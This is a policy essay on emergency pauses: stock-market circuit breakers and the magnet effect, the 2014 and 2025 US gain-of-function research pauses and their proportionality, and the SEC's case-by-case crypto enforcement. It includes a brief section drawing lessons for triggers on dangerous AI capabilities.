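The exchanges set the first triggers at falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were then about 12% and 19% of the index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but when the first one fired that October, the market was down only 4.54%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and 24 minutes later the second trigger closed the market for the day. The exchanges then switched to percentages, with the lowest trigger at a 10% fall. In May 2010 the Dow fell about 9% and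 rebounded within minutes without reaching that trigger, so the exchanges tightened the rule.

Under the current rules, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, stops US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies from 3:25pm onward. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% trigger fired four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

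| Date in 2020 | Halt began | Reopening began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13am | 9:49:13am | Down 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44am | 9:50:44am | Down 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01am | 9:45:01am | Down 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17pm | 1:11:17pm | Down 5.2% |

The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and price swings then settled. The system's operators test it four times a year, so the exchanges had rehearsed. A few steps still depended on people. Staff at the futures exchange CME halted trading manually, about a minute late each time, and options exchanges had to cancel around 5,000 trades.

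The halts are excellent evidence that automatic triggers are credible, because the exchanges followed the rule to the second. The evidence that halts calm markets is weaker, because exchanges and trading firms were judging their own system and violent price swings often settle without a halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* compared changes in trading around the halts and found mixed effects. Volatility and trading costs rose just after reopening, but buyers returned, especially for the shares that had fallen furthest, and its overall conclusion favours the halts. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, saw no obvious sign in March 2020 that the market had stopped working and thought it would probably have been fine without the halts.

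A price trigger responds the same way to panic as to a sensible reaction to bad news. In *Breaking news*, Winkelmann and Yao (2026) studied halts that begin immediately after economic announcements and showed that the trigger rules make it harder to estimate how far the news itself moved prices.

### Four days in China

China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A move of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would end it for the day.

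On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% trigger at 1:12pm, which halted trading for 15 minutes. The market was shut for the day by 1:33pm. On 7 January, trading first halted at 9:42am, and the market closed for the day at 9:58am, about a minute after reopening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said that the mechanism had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

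After the two US halts of October 1997, American officials and exchanges thought that the low triggers, the small gap between them and the threat of closure for the day might have added to the selling. China later set its triggers only two percentage points apart, in a market that normally moves more than the American one. The first two US triggers are now six points apart, and the third, which ends trading for the day, is another seven points away.

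The Chinese rule was easy to reverse, and the regulator deserves some credit for dropping it within a week. But it was not very proportionate, because a fairly ordinary bad day could shut the whole market.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices down and makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) showed that it can arise even among rational traders in a market with no other flaws.

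Their model has two groups of investors, one more optimistic than the other. The optimists borrow to buy extra shares. Trading stops if the price falls to (1 − α) times its opening level, where α might be 0.07, and it does not resume before the final date. Without a circuit breaker, the share price S lies between the two groups' valuations:

1/S = w/S₁ + (1 − w)/S₂

Here S₁ is the price if everyone were optimistic, S₂ is the price if everyone were pessimistic, and w is the optimists' share of total wealth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S₁ is 100, S₂ is 90 and optimists hold 80% of the wealth. The price is then about 97.8.

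An optimist who has borrowed cannot sell during a halt, and could be ruined if bad news arrives. Optimists therefore have to pay off their loans before trading stops by selling their shares to pessimists, who are willing to hold them only at their own price of 90. Because everybody can see this coming, optimists start selling as the trigger gets closer, and the price drifts down without any news. A market with only a few pessimists can be more fragile. If optimists held 95% of the wealth, the normal price would be about 99.4, and the potential fall to 90 would be even larger.

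The model also implies that records from before a circuit breaker existed will understate how often it will fire, because traders were not yet reacting to it. A regulator who uses those records to choose a threshold may set it too tight.

The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), tests these predictions. As Vereckey describes, it uses S&P 500 futures trades from 2013 to 2020 and measures how far the market was from the nearest trigger. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading increased and sharp falls became more likely than sharp rises. This fits the model, but a market close to a trigger has already fallen sharply that day, and bad news alone could produce some of the same pattern.

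The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March 2020, for example, the index fell 6.07% and then rose again before reaching 7%. But the index had fallen 6% or more on only five days since the early 2010s, and the group declined to judge the 20% trigger for lack of data. That trigger halts trading for the rest of the day, which makes it the closest match to the halt in the model, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks.

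The Chinese data suggest a narrower effect. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, compares minute-by-minute futures prices before and during the four days the rule was in force. Sudden jumps became more likely as the index neared the 5% trigger, but ordinary volatility and the chance of a further fall did not increase. The paper found jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) before the rule and 10 of 624 minutes (1.6%) under it. Near the trigger, demand for immediate trades rose while the supply of offers stayed flat.

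Ten jumps in four days is a small sample. The researchers mention no major news that week, but China's central bank was letting the currency weaken, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The magnet effect probably made the falls worse but is unlikely to have caused them alone.

### Triggers for dangerous capabilities

Like a bank's capital ratio, a test of a finished AI model gives a late warning, because the company has already built the model. Earlier signs, such as an unusually fast fall in perplexity, would give overseers more time, but GAO's figures suggest that most such alarms would be false. These signs could justify extra testing and tighter security, but heavier measures should wait for direct evidence.

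AI developers may also change their behaviour near a threshold. A company that expects a long ban once its model crosses the threshold has reason to release the model early, postpone a test or choose a more flattering baseline. Nobody has measured this as economists have measured selling before a trading halt, but China's experience is a good argument for a mild first step and a wide gap before any severe one. OpenAI's promise to halt development at its highest level is closer to a 20% trigger than to a 15-minute pause.

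The most useful feature to copy from US exchanges is that trading halts end automatically. Trading normally resumes after 15 minutes, so nobody has to argue for reopening. A regulator could likewise suspend new customers' access to a model for two weeks, and the suspension would lapse unless a named official published evidence for extending it. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic had no such limit. Automatic endings suit models that a company runs on its own computers, but not the release of a model's files or an experiment with a dangerous virus, where one premature restart could do permanent harm.

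The measurements behind these triggers are much harder to copy for AI. The company behind the S&P 500 recalculates it every second from public prices, and banks report their capital every quarter under common definitions. Even so, the capital ratios did not reveal the weakness of Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are slower and more ambiguous, and the developer usually runs them. Exchanges also had three decades to adjust the percentage drops that halt trading, and several failures to learn from, whereas AI companies' triggers have fired only a handful of times.

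A market-wide halt also stops every trader at once, so none loses business by complying, whereas an AI company that obeys its own threshold could lose business to competitors that continue.

Regulators who cannot agree on a numerical threshold can still set a time limit, because choosing a review date doesn't require them to measure the danger. The US government set neither a threshold nor a time limit when it stopped funding certain virus research in 2014.

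## Sizing a pause when there is no plan

The first halt to this kind of research had a time limit, which the researchers set themselves. Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had done the ferret experiments, and NIH had paid for both projects. They used ferrets because the animals catch and pass on flu much as people do. Fouchier's group put a few mutations into H5N1 and passed it from ferret to ferret until it could travel through the air. Kawaoka's group mutated the surface protein of H5N1 and attached it to the flu virus behind the 2009 pandemic. The biosecurity advisory board first wanted key details left out of the papers, then supported publication in March 2012.

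The 39 researchers who stopped work in January 2012 chose 60 days to leave time for an international discussion. They could decide when to stop, but restarting depended on governments, which had not promised to act quickly. The researchers ended the halt a year later but told colleagues not to resume in countries without settled rules, including the United States. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government released its new rules the following month. The 60 days reflected how long the researchers were willing to wait and had little to do with how long governments would take.

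*History of Research Oversight Policies*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes a framework for H5N1 that was part of the new rules. Officials had to review any proposal expected to produce H5N1 that spread between mammals by respiratory droplets. This definition covered one virus gaining one ability, and officials soon extended it to H7N9. They could have used it again when they next wanted a pause, in October 2014, but they chose much broader wording.

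### What the 2014 pause covered

The pause began on 17 October 2014 with NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2014), which cited recent safety lapses at federal laboratories as the reason. The best-known lapses involved anthrax and smallpox, which the pause did not cover. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, called the pause "a knee-jerk reaction" in Scientific American, which also reported that the White House seemed to be responding to lobbying by critics of the research.

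The choice of target was more sensible than it looked, because mistakes with anthrax were a good reason to worry about flu. The expected harm from a laboratory is the chance of an escape multiplied by the damage an escape would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lapses led officials to raise their estimate of that chance from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1 in 200. Anthrax does not normally spread from person to person, so an escape might kill 50 people, and expected deaths would rise from 0.05 a year to 0.25. For a flu virus that could kill a million people, the same revision would raise expected deaths from 1,000 a year to 5,000.

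They were a weaker reason to stop everything the wording covered. In answers to researchers' questions, the U.S. Government (2014) said it would release no new money for experiments reasonably expected to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful to mammals, or better at spreading between them through the air. (MERS and SARS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.) A footnote extended "influenza" to every strain, including mild ones. "Mammals" included mice, so an experiment expected to make a virus more harmful to mice was covered even if the virus spread no better.

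This was a particular problem for MERS, which does not make ordinary mice ill. Researchers who want to test a vaccine or drug in mice may first adapt the virus until it does, which makes it more harmful to a mammal. The critics who had lobbied for a pause were worried about pandemics, but adapting a virus to mice does not normally make it better at infecting people. Officials exempted computer modelling, work on isolated genes and routine flu surveillance, but not animal models.

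The same wording allowed the study that critics later most wanted the pause to stop. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, funded through an NIH grant to the US non-profit EcoHealth Alliance, put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. The modified viruses could infect human cells. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), some people argue that the pause should have covered this work, while others reply that WIV1 could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced anything. NIH took the second view.

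U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against such research, reports in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* that when EcoHealth proposed further experiments in 2016, NIH managers referred them to an internal committee. NIH let the work continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if a new virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. This trigger was unusual in specifying a number, but it relied on the researchers to report on themselves. NIH later accused EcoHealth of failing to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

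Both problems came from comparing each virus with its parent. The definition covered an experiment that made a mild virus slightly worse, but it might not have covered one that combined parts of viruses already able to infect people. A definition based on the finished virus's danger to people would have handled both cases better.

### How many projects stopped

NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might cover. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022) counts 18 affected projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions, leaving 11. The service's 2025 report describes 18 letters about these projects that one NIH institute sent to 14 institutions. The letters asked researchers to work out whether the pause applied to them, and the government warned at the time that the number of projects might change.

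When the pause ended, the New York Times reported that it had at first covered 21 projects and that NIH had exempted ten, five of them on MERS. That leaves 11 projects paused, the same number as when seven of 18 are exempted. The simplest explanation is that NIH found three more projects after its first letters and exempted those too. If so, 18 and seven are the figures for the first round, and 21 and ten are the figures for the whole period.

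Officials released a large share of what they had stopped, 39% or 48% depending on the count. Exemptions were designed for urgent work, not to correct mistakes in scope. A researcher had to contact the agency's programme staff, who first decided whether the pause covered the experiment. If it did, they considered whether the work was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the head of the agency then had to confirm this in writing. A harmless experiment that fitted the pause's wording could therefore go ahead only if it was urgent. MERS work had a good claim because people were dying of the disease, but a study of mild flu would have had a poor one.

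The government stopped work under contracts and asked holders of existing grants to pause voluntarily. In NPR's *U.S. to temporarily halt funding for controversial virus research* (2014), Kawaoka promised not to start new projects and to consult NIH about experiments already under way. Researchers who need another grant from the same agency have a strong reason to agree to such a request, so it may have had nearly the same effect as a ban.

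### Half the pause came after the advice

Officials intended the review to take 12 months. They asked the biosecurity board to make recommendations and the National Research Council to hold two public meetings. NIH also hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to study the risks and benefits, and the firm delivered more than a thousand pages in 2016.

Gryphon mostly compared altered viruses with their natural parents, so it could advise officials on which experiments would make an escape worse. It could not estimate how likely an escape was, the question raised by the lapses of 2014, because it lacked good enough records of laboratory accidents. Records were still inadequate in 2025, when the Congressional Research Service found that reporting rules differ between institutions and nobody collects all the incidents in one place. Officials could have used the pause to start such a collection.

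In its May 2016 advice, the board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function studies was risky enough to need extra oversight. It proposed extra oversight for studies that would produce a virus likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. These criteria largely solved the problem with mice.

The White House turned the advice into guidance in January 2017 and allowed each department to end its own pause by setting up a matching review. The health department did so that December, 38 months after the pause began. The board had finished its work after 19 months, so officials spent the second half of the pause deciding how to organise the reviews while one administration replaced another. A deadline for that decision would have shortened the pause more than a deadline for the study.

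NIH referred two of the interrupted projects to the new review in 2018. ASPR's *Research Reviews* identifies them as a study of how H7N9 might come to spread through the air and a study of how bird flu viruses spread between mammals. Both had won funding in 2013. During the pause, the laboratories used the money for other research within the same awards, which limited the damage. The reviewers agreed that no safer method would answer the questions as well, and approved the projects with changes meant to lower the risks and raise the benefits. NIH's infectious disease institute released the money for the two projects in 2019, more than four years after the work had stopped. Its support for the second project ended in August 2020.

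By the standard officials eventually adopted, two of the original 18 projects needed special review. This may exaggerate how poorly officials chose which projects to pause, because other researchers may have dropped or changed their experiments while they waited, and nobody had agreed on the standard in 2014. But the narrower definition for H5N1 and H7N9 was available. Officials could have stopped the experiments it covered at once and given other researchers a month to describe their work before deciding whether to stop it.

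### Four reviews in seven years

The health department's 2017 framework stayed in force until 2025, and its reviewers examined four projects in that time. NIH chose which proposals to send to the reviewers. It had to refer work it "reasonably anticipated" would create, transfer or use an enhanced virus that was both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people.

Sources disagree about the results of the reviews. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service counted three projects, all approved, the third with extra safeguards. ASPR counts four, because NIH referred another in 2024. It also reports that the reviewers rejected the riskiest part of the third project and NIH funded only the rest. They also rejected the fourth, which NIH did not fund. ASPR's account is more recent and comes from the department that ran the reviews, so the better count is two approvals and two refusals.

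Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University and a fierce critic of this research, argued that NIH had kept risky projects away from the reviewers by failing to flag them. Reason (2025) describes a wider, long-standing complaint that neither the 2014 pause nor the framework restricted the most dangerous experiments. Virologists who defend the work argue that a well-aimed rule should lead to very few reviews, because very few experiments could produce a virus capable of causing a pandemic.

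They also think the experiments are worth some risk. Viruses keep mutating, and researchers who know which mutations matter can watch for them and prepare vaccines. Some defenders add that only these experiments can prove that a natural virus could become able to cause a pandemic. Critics reply that vaccines against whole families of viruses, or experiments on weakened strains, could bring much of the benefit without the danger.

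A short list of reviews could reflect either restraint or evasion. Because the reviewers refused half of what they saw, a scientist with a risky idea had good reason to change it before anyone referred it. NIH staff who admired a project also had good reason to interpret "highly transmissible" strictly. Congress's auditors found in January 2023 that the framework gave no standard for deciding what someone should reasonably anticipate, which made a strict interpretation easy to defend. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many projects researchers withdrew after a referral, and the department did not release the reviewers' assessments.

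The evidence for excessive secrecy is stronger than the evidence for deliberate evasion. The main fault was letting the agency that wanted to fund the research decide in private whether anyone else should review it. If NIH had published an annual list of the proposals it considered referring but did not, with a sentence explaining each decision, outsiders could have judged Ebright's accusation.

### A replacement cancelled the day before it began

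The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributed it to the pandemic and to concern about the Wuhan experiments, which had used bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The strictest review, previously limited to "highly" virulent viruses, could now cover viruses likely to cause moderate disease and experiments that helped a virus get past existing immunity. A second, larger category of research needed review only by the researchers' own institution and the agency funding it. In Zimmer and Mueller (2024), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would still learn little about individual projects.

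Institutions had a year to prepare for the policy. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), which gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until they finished.

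The administration had a case for replacing the 2024 policy, which still relied heavily on funders and universities to police themselves. It wanted independent oversight and real penalties. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that Lipsitch cautiously supported the order. But the administration could have let the 2024 policy take effect while it wrote a stricter one. Instead it discarded a finished policy and improvised a halt until it had a new one.

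The order defined dangerous research using a list of seven kinds of experiment, taken with small changes from a 2012 policy. They include making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The 2012 policy applied the list to 15 named agents and toxins, and required a review of any experiment that matched it. The 2025 order applied it to any infectious agent or toxin, and required matching experiments to stop. The only other condition was that the research "could result in significant societal consequences", which the order did not define.

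### Why tuberculosis research stopped

NIH carried out the suspension through its *Implementation Update* (2025), a notice of 18 June that gave grant holders 12 days to search their projects for matching work. NIH was stricter than it had to be, because it would not accept requests for exceptions, while the order allowed exceptions that agencies reported to the White House science office.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 were for research on tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for better treatment of the disease. Officials had flagged 12 of these for conferring resistance to treatment. To study how a tuberculosis drug fails, researchers commonly grow the bacteria in its presence and examine the survivors' genes. The survivors are resistant, so the experiment counts as conferring resistance, but similar strains already circulate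 among patients. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) complained in a letter for 40 organisations that laboratories had safely used some of the halted methods for more than 40 years.

NIH staff had tried to prevent this. They listed the projects that might match the definition, then removed those they considered safe. The deputy director, Matthew Memoli, ordered them to submit the full list. In a statement reposted by OncoDaily, NIH said that its staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which projects were truly dangerous, and that officials would make the final decision under the new policy. Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that the longer list included nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies staff had judged safe.

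Memoli's approach would have been defensible for a few weeks. A responder who doesn't yet know which projects are dangerous can reasonably stop all the candidates, as long as someone then sorts them. NIH postponed the sorting until a new policy was in place, but nobody had written that policy.

### Deadlines and the rules in late 2026

| Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | 3 August 2025 | Missed, with NIH guidance on a new policy in November 2026 |
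| Policy to replace the 2024 rules | 2 September 2025 | Issued on 20 July 2026, 321 days late |
| Strategy for privately funded research | 1 November 2025 | Missed, with officials still planning to explore options in July 2026 |
| Single federal review body | 18 October 2026 | Health department had promised details "at a later date" |
| Guidance from funding agencies | 17 November 2026 | NIH's still awaited on 16 November |
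| Review committees at research institutions | 16 January 2027 | Not yet due |

Even supporters of the order noticed the delays. *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, pointed out that the deadline for the strategy on private research had passed. It recommended that Congress put such policies into law, because a later president can cancel an executive order as easily as this order cancelled the previous policy.

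*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, or has a substantial risk of achieving one, if it could seriously harm society. The ban includes work on mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's normal molecules. Research that merely has the potential for such an outcome goes to the new review body, which should normally give its advice within 90 days. Projects critical to national security or needed in a declared emergency can get an answer within 30 days. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose up to five years of federal funding.

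The policy fixes some of the flaws in the 2017 framework. Agencies will no longer review their own projects, the review body will publish annual reports, and it can audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declared their work not dangerous. If an agency or laboratory were hiding risky projects, as Ebright suspected, such an audit could reveal it.

The definition is still a problem because officials have to distinguish a "substantial risk" of a dangerous outcome, which leads to a ban, from a "non-trivial likelihood", which leads to a review. Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, went further and saw it as an attempt to discourage all research on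 infectious disease, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of the microbiology society argued that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

The suspension continued under the new policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, kept the flagged projects on hold until agencies issued guidance and the review body existed. Huxiu put the number of projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis. On 16 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for researchers, still advised them to watch for NIH's guidance. When the guidance comes, the projects will become eligible for review rather than restart immediately,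 and the review can take another three months.

### Scoring the two pauses

| | 2014 pause | 2025 pause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Projects stopped | 18 at first | More than 40 |
| Exemptions | Seven at first, probably ten in all | NIH accepted no requests |
| Intended length | 12 months | 120 days |
| Actual length | 38 months | More than 18 months by mid-November 2026 |

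The 2014 pause was moderately proportionate. Officials limited it to viruses that could plausibly cause a pandemic and corrected many of their mistakes, but its wording should never have covered mild flu or mouse models. The 2025 pause was much less proportionate, because about half the suspended projects concerned a slow-spreading disease that doctors can usually treat.

On credibility, both sets of officials stopped the work they said they would stop, and NIH took only about six weeks to do so in 2025. But neither kept to its timetable. The 2014 pause lasted about three times as long as intended, and the 2025 pause had already lasted more than four times as long as intended. If the same government announces "120 days" again, researchers will probably not plan around it.

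Officials could legally have lifted either pause with a single notice, but each time the condition for ending it became more demanding. In 2014 they promised to end the pause once the government had adopted a policy, but after the White House issued one in January 2017, work had to wait for each department to set up its own review. The 2025 order suspended research at least until officials completed a new policy. A month later NIH changed this to the policy's implementation, which by July 2026 required both guidance and a review body. The words "at least" made the stricter condition consistent with the order, but never gave researchers a date on which they could demand an answer. The 2014 pause was still somewhat more reversible, because it did end and the laboratories had been able to use their money for other work.

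In both cases, delay did the officials little harm, and most of the burden fell on the researchers. If the officials did nothing, the pause continued. A small sunset clause would suit projects like the tuberculosis studies. Their pause would end automatically, as a trading halt does, unless an official made a finding about the project within 60 days. Airborne bird flu experiments should stay stopped until someone clears them, so officials have to separate the two kinds of project within the first few weeks. NIH staff had begun to do this in 2025, before Memoli told them to put back the projects they had removed.

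## Applying existing law to a new technology

The US government could halt virus research by refusing to fund it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, had no such control over cryptocurrency because its invention hadn't required federal money. The SEC relied on two laws Congress passed after the stock market crash of 1929. It applied them to digital assets mostly by suing people, one case at a time, until new leadership dropped many of the cases in 2025.

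### A market without middlemen

When two strangers trade over the internet, each risks handing something over and getting nothing back. In the stock market, firms manage this risk. Brokers hold customers' money and place their orders, exchanges match buyers with sellers, and clearing houses stand between the two sides so that neither loses if the other fails to pay. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires these firms to register with the government, and the Securities Act of 1933 requires many issuers of securities to publish information about themselves. Regulators can therefore protect millions of investors by supervising far fewer companies.

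In 2008 a programmer using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed Bitcoin, a currency that would work without any of these firms. Many computers keep copies of its ledger, the blockchain. When somebody makes a payment, computers on the network check it and add it to the chain, and their owners can earn new coins for the work. Other programmers later built applications on blockchains and issued their own tokens. Anyone could create a token and sell it worldwide, and completed transfers were irreversible.

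Many of the old securities rules place duties on people who might not exist in a crypto network. Judge Stephanos Bibas described this problem and others in a separate opinion in *Coinbase Inc v. SEC* (2025), a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit. A broker must keep "physical possession or control" of customers' assets, but a token has no physical form. The law defines a clearing agency so broadly that almost anyone who helps to validate a transaction could be one. If a network has no central team, nobody can file its accounts.

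In practice, middlemen returned because many people found it easier to buy tokens through a company such as Coinbase, a US trading platform that records trades largely on its own ledger. Regulators therefore had companies to supervise in this part of the market, but they had no settled answer to whether the tokens Coinbase sold were securities.

### The Howey test

Securities laws cover "investment contracts" as well as ordinary shares and bonds. The Supreme Court defined the term in 1946, in a case about W. J. Howey, a Florida company that sold strips of orange grove along with a contract to tend the trees. Under the Howey test, an arrangement is an investment contract if people invest money in a common enterprise and expect a profit from other people's efforts.

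In 2017 the SEC applied the test to tokens from The DAO, an investment fund that ran on software on the Ethereum blockchain.

| Part of the test | The DAO's tokens |
|---|---|
| Investment of money | Buyers paid in ether, Ethereum's own coin |
| Common enterprise | The payments went into one fund for projects |
| Expectation of profit | Holders would share in the projects' earnings |
| Efforts of others | Holders could vote, but only on proposals approved by curators whom the founders had picked |

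The SEC concluded that the tokens were securities. In its announcement of 25 July, it warned that other token sales might come under the same laws, depending on "the facts and circumstances" (SEC, 2017).

The DAO was an easy case because its tokens worked much like shares. Filecoin is harder because holders can use its token to rent storage space on other people's hard drives. Someone who buys the token to store files is a customer, but someone who buys the same token because the developers might make the network popular looks more like an investor. Bibas suggested that some tokens might be securities when they are new but stop being so once the network no longer depends on its promoters.

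The Howey test for investment contracts is a standard, not a rule, so a court usually decides afterwards whether a seller broke the law. This makes the test hard to evade, and courts have applied it to pay-phone leases, a cosmetics pyramid scheme and an online game that imitated stock trading. Regulators also cannot tell whether a token is a security by reading its code, because that depends on how people sold it and what they promised.

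### Six years from warning to crackdown

After the DAO report, the SEC mainly pursued fraud and tokens that resembled shares. In 2018 a senior official, William Hinman, said that a digital asset "all by itself is not a security". The next year SEC staff published a framework for applying the Howey test. Davis Polk's *An update* counts more than 60 considerations in the framework and calls it impossible to apply consistently, though the law firm represents cryptocurrency companies. Meanwhile, thousands of token sales went ahead without SEC action, and the market grew to $3 trillion.

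SEC chair Gary Gensler told Congress in May 2021 that only legislators could really improve protection for customers of cryptocurrency exchanges. By September 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were about 70% below their peak, Gensler believed that "the vast majority" of nearly 10,000 tokens were securities. Two months later FTX, a large exchange, collapsed and turned out to be a fraud. The SEC sued Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 5 June 2023 and Coinbase the next day.

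In its suit against Coinbase, the SEC named as securities six tokens that Binance also offered, but it left them out of its suit against Binance. It named three other tokens that both exchanges offered only in the Binance suit. The SEC had said that its lists were not complete, so the two complaints did not strictly contradict each other, but a third exchange could not have used the lists to work out what it was allowed to sell.

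Gensler had repeatedly invited companies to "come in and register". Bibas recounts that some brokers, including eToro and Cumberland, tried to register but learned they could deal only in bitcoin and ether. Such an invitation isn't credible if the companies that accept it cannot continue most of their business.

### Two judges, two answers

The SEC sued Ripple Labs, a payments company, in December 2020 for selling a token called XRP without registering the sales. On 13 July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres found that XRP "is not in and of itself" an investment contract (Mayer Brown, 2023). The result depended on the type of sale, and Greenberg Traurig's *SEC v. Ripple Labs, Inc., et al* gives the sums involved.

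| How Ripple distributed XRP | Value | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sales to institutions, under contract | $728 million | Unregistered sale of securities |
| Sales on exchanges | $757 million | Not a sale of securities |
| Payments to employees and others | $609 million | Not a sale of securities |

The institutions knew they were giving money to Ripple and had heard its plans for XRP, while buyers on an exchange could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to another seller. The distinction follows from the Howey test, but it had the odd result of giving the protection of the securities laws to large institutions and not to members of the public.

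The SEC then asked for about $2 billion. On 7 August 2024 Judge Torres imposed a penalty of $125,035,150 and barred Ripple from further violations. She refused to make Ripple hand over its profits because the SEC had not proved that investors were harmed, according to Fenwick's *SEC v. Ripple Decision Makes Waves in Digital Assets Enforcement*. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *XRP soars as judge rejects SEC call for $2 billion fine* (2024) said the penalty was about 6% of what the SEC had wanted and expected it to weaken the agency in settlement talks.

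SEC (2023) accused Coinbase of acting as an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering as any of them. It also objected to Coinbase's staking programme, in which customers earn rewards by committing their coins to help run a blockchain. On 27 March 2024, Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the case proceed but dismissed the claim about Coinbase's Wallet software (Justia, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Coinbase, Inc. et al*, 2024).

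Failla worked in the same New York federal court as Torres but saw exchange sales differently. Duane Morris' *Coinbase Effort to Dismiss SEC Suit Falls Short* (2024) explains that Failla found little logic in treating people who buy from the issuer differently from those who buy on an exchange after hearing the issuer's promises. Neither ruling bound other judges, so seven years after the DAO report, companies still could not be sure how the law treated exchange sales, the most common way of buying a token.

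An appeals court could have settled whether digital assets are investment contracts. In January 2025 Failla allowed Coinbase to seek an early appeal on that question, as Blockworks' *‘Arbitrary and capricious’ strikes again* mentions. The SEC dropped the case about seven weeks later, and in August it and Ripple abandoned their appeals too. Courts can gradually clarify the law through case-by-case enforcement, as its defenders say, but only if the agency pursues cases until the courts rule.

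### Why the SEC could sue first

US agencies may make policy either by writing general rules after public comment or by deciding individual cases. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 1947 in another SEC case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* It preferred rules where possible, but left the choice mainly to "the informed discretion of the administrative agency". An agency might need to decide case by case because it could not have foreseen a problem, knows too little about it to set a general rule, or faces situations too varied for one rule to cover.

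The first two reasons fit a capability surprise well, and they weaken with time. In 2017 the SEC could fairly say it was still learning about tokens, but by 2023 it had studied them for six years and was confident enough to seek penalties.

Coinbase asked the SEC in July 2022 to write rules for digital assets. The SEC sued Coinbase while considering the request, then rejected the request in December 2023. It said in one paragraph that it disagreed that existing law was unworkable, had other priorities, and might learn more from work already in progress.

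On 13 January 2025 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on that refusal and declined to order the SEC to write rules. A company sued under a new interpretation that it could not have expected can raise that as a defence, and a court can dismiss the case. The judges mentioned a rare case in which a court had forced an agency to act, after the workplace safety regulator had spent almost ten years failing to limit a chemical that causes cancer, whereas Coinbase's losses were mainly financial.

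But the court also found the SEC's explanation "conclusory and insufficiently reasoned" and sent the request back to the agency for a better explanation. Any of the three reasons might have been enough if the SEC had explained it. The workplace regulator, for example, had won an earlier case by naming three more urgent dangers and explaining why they came first.

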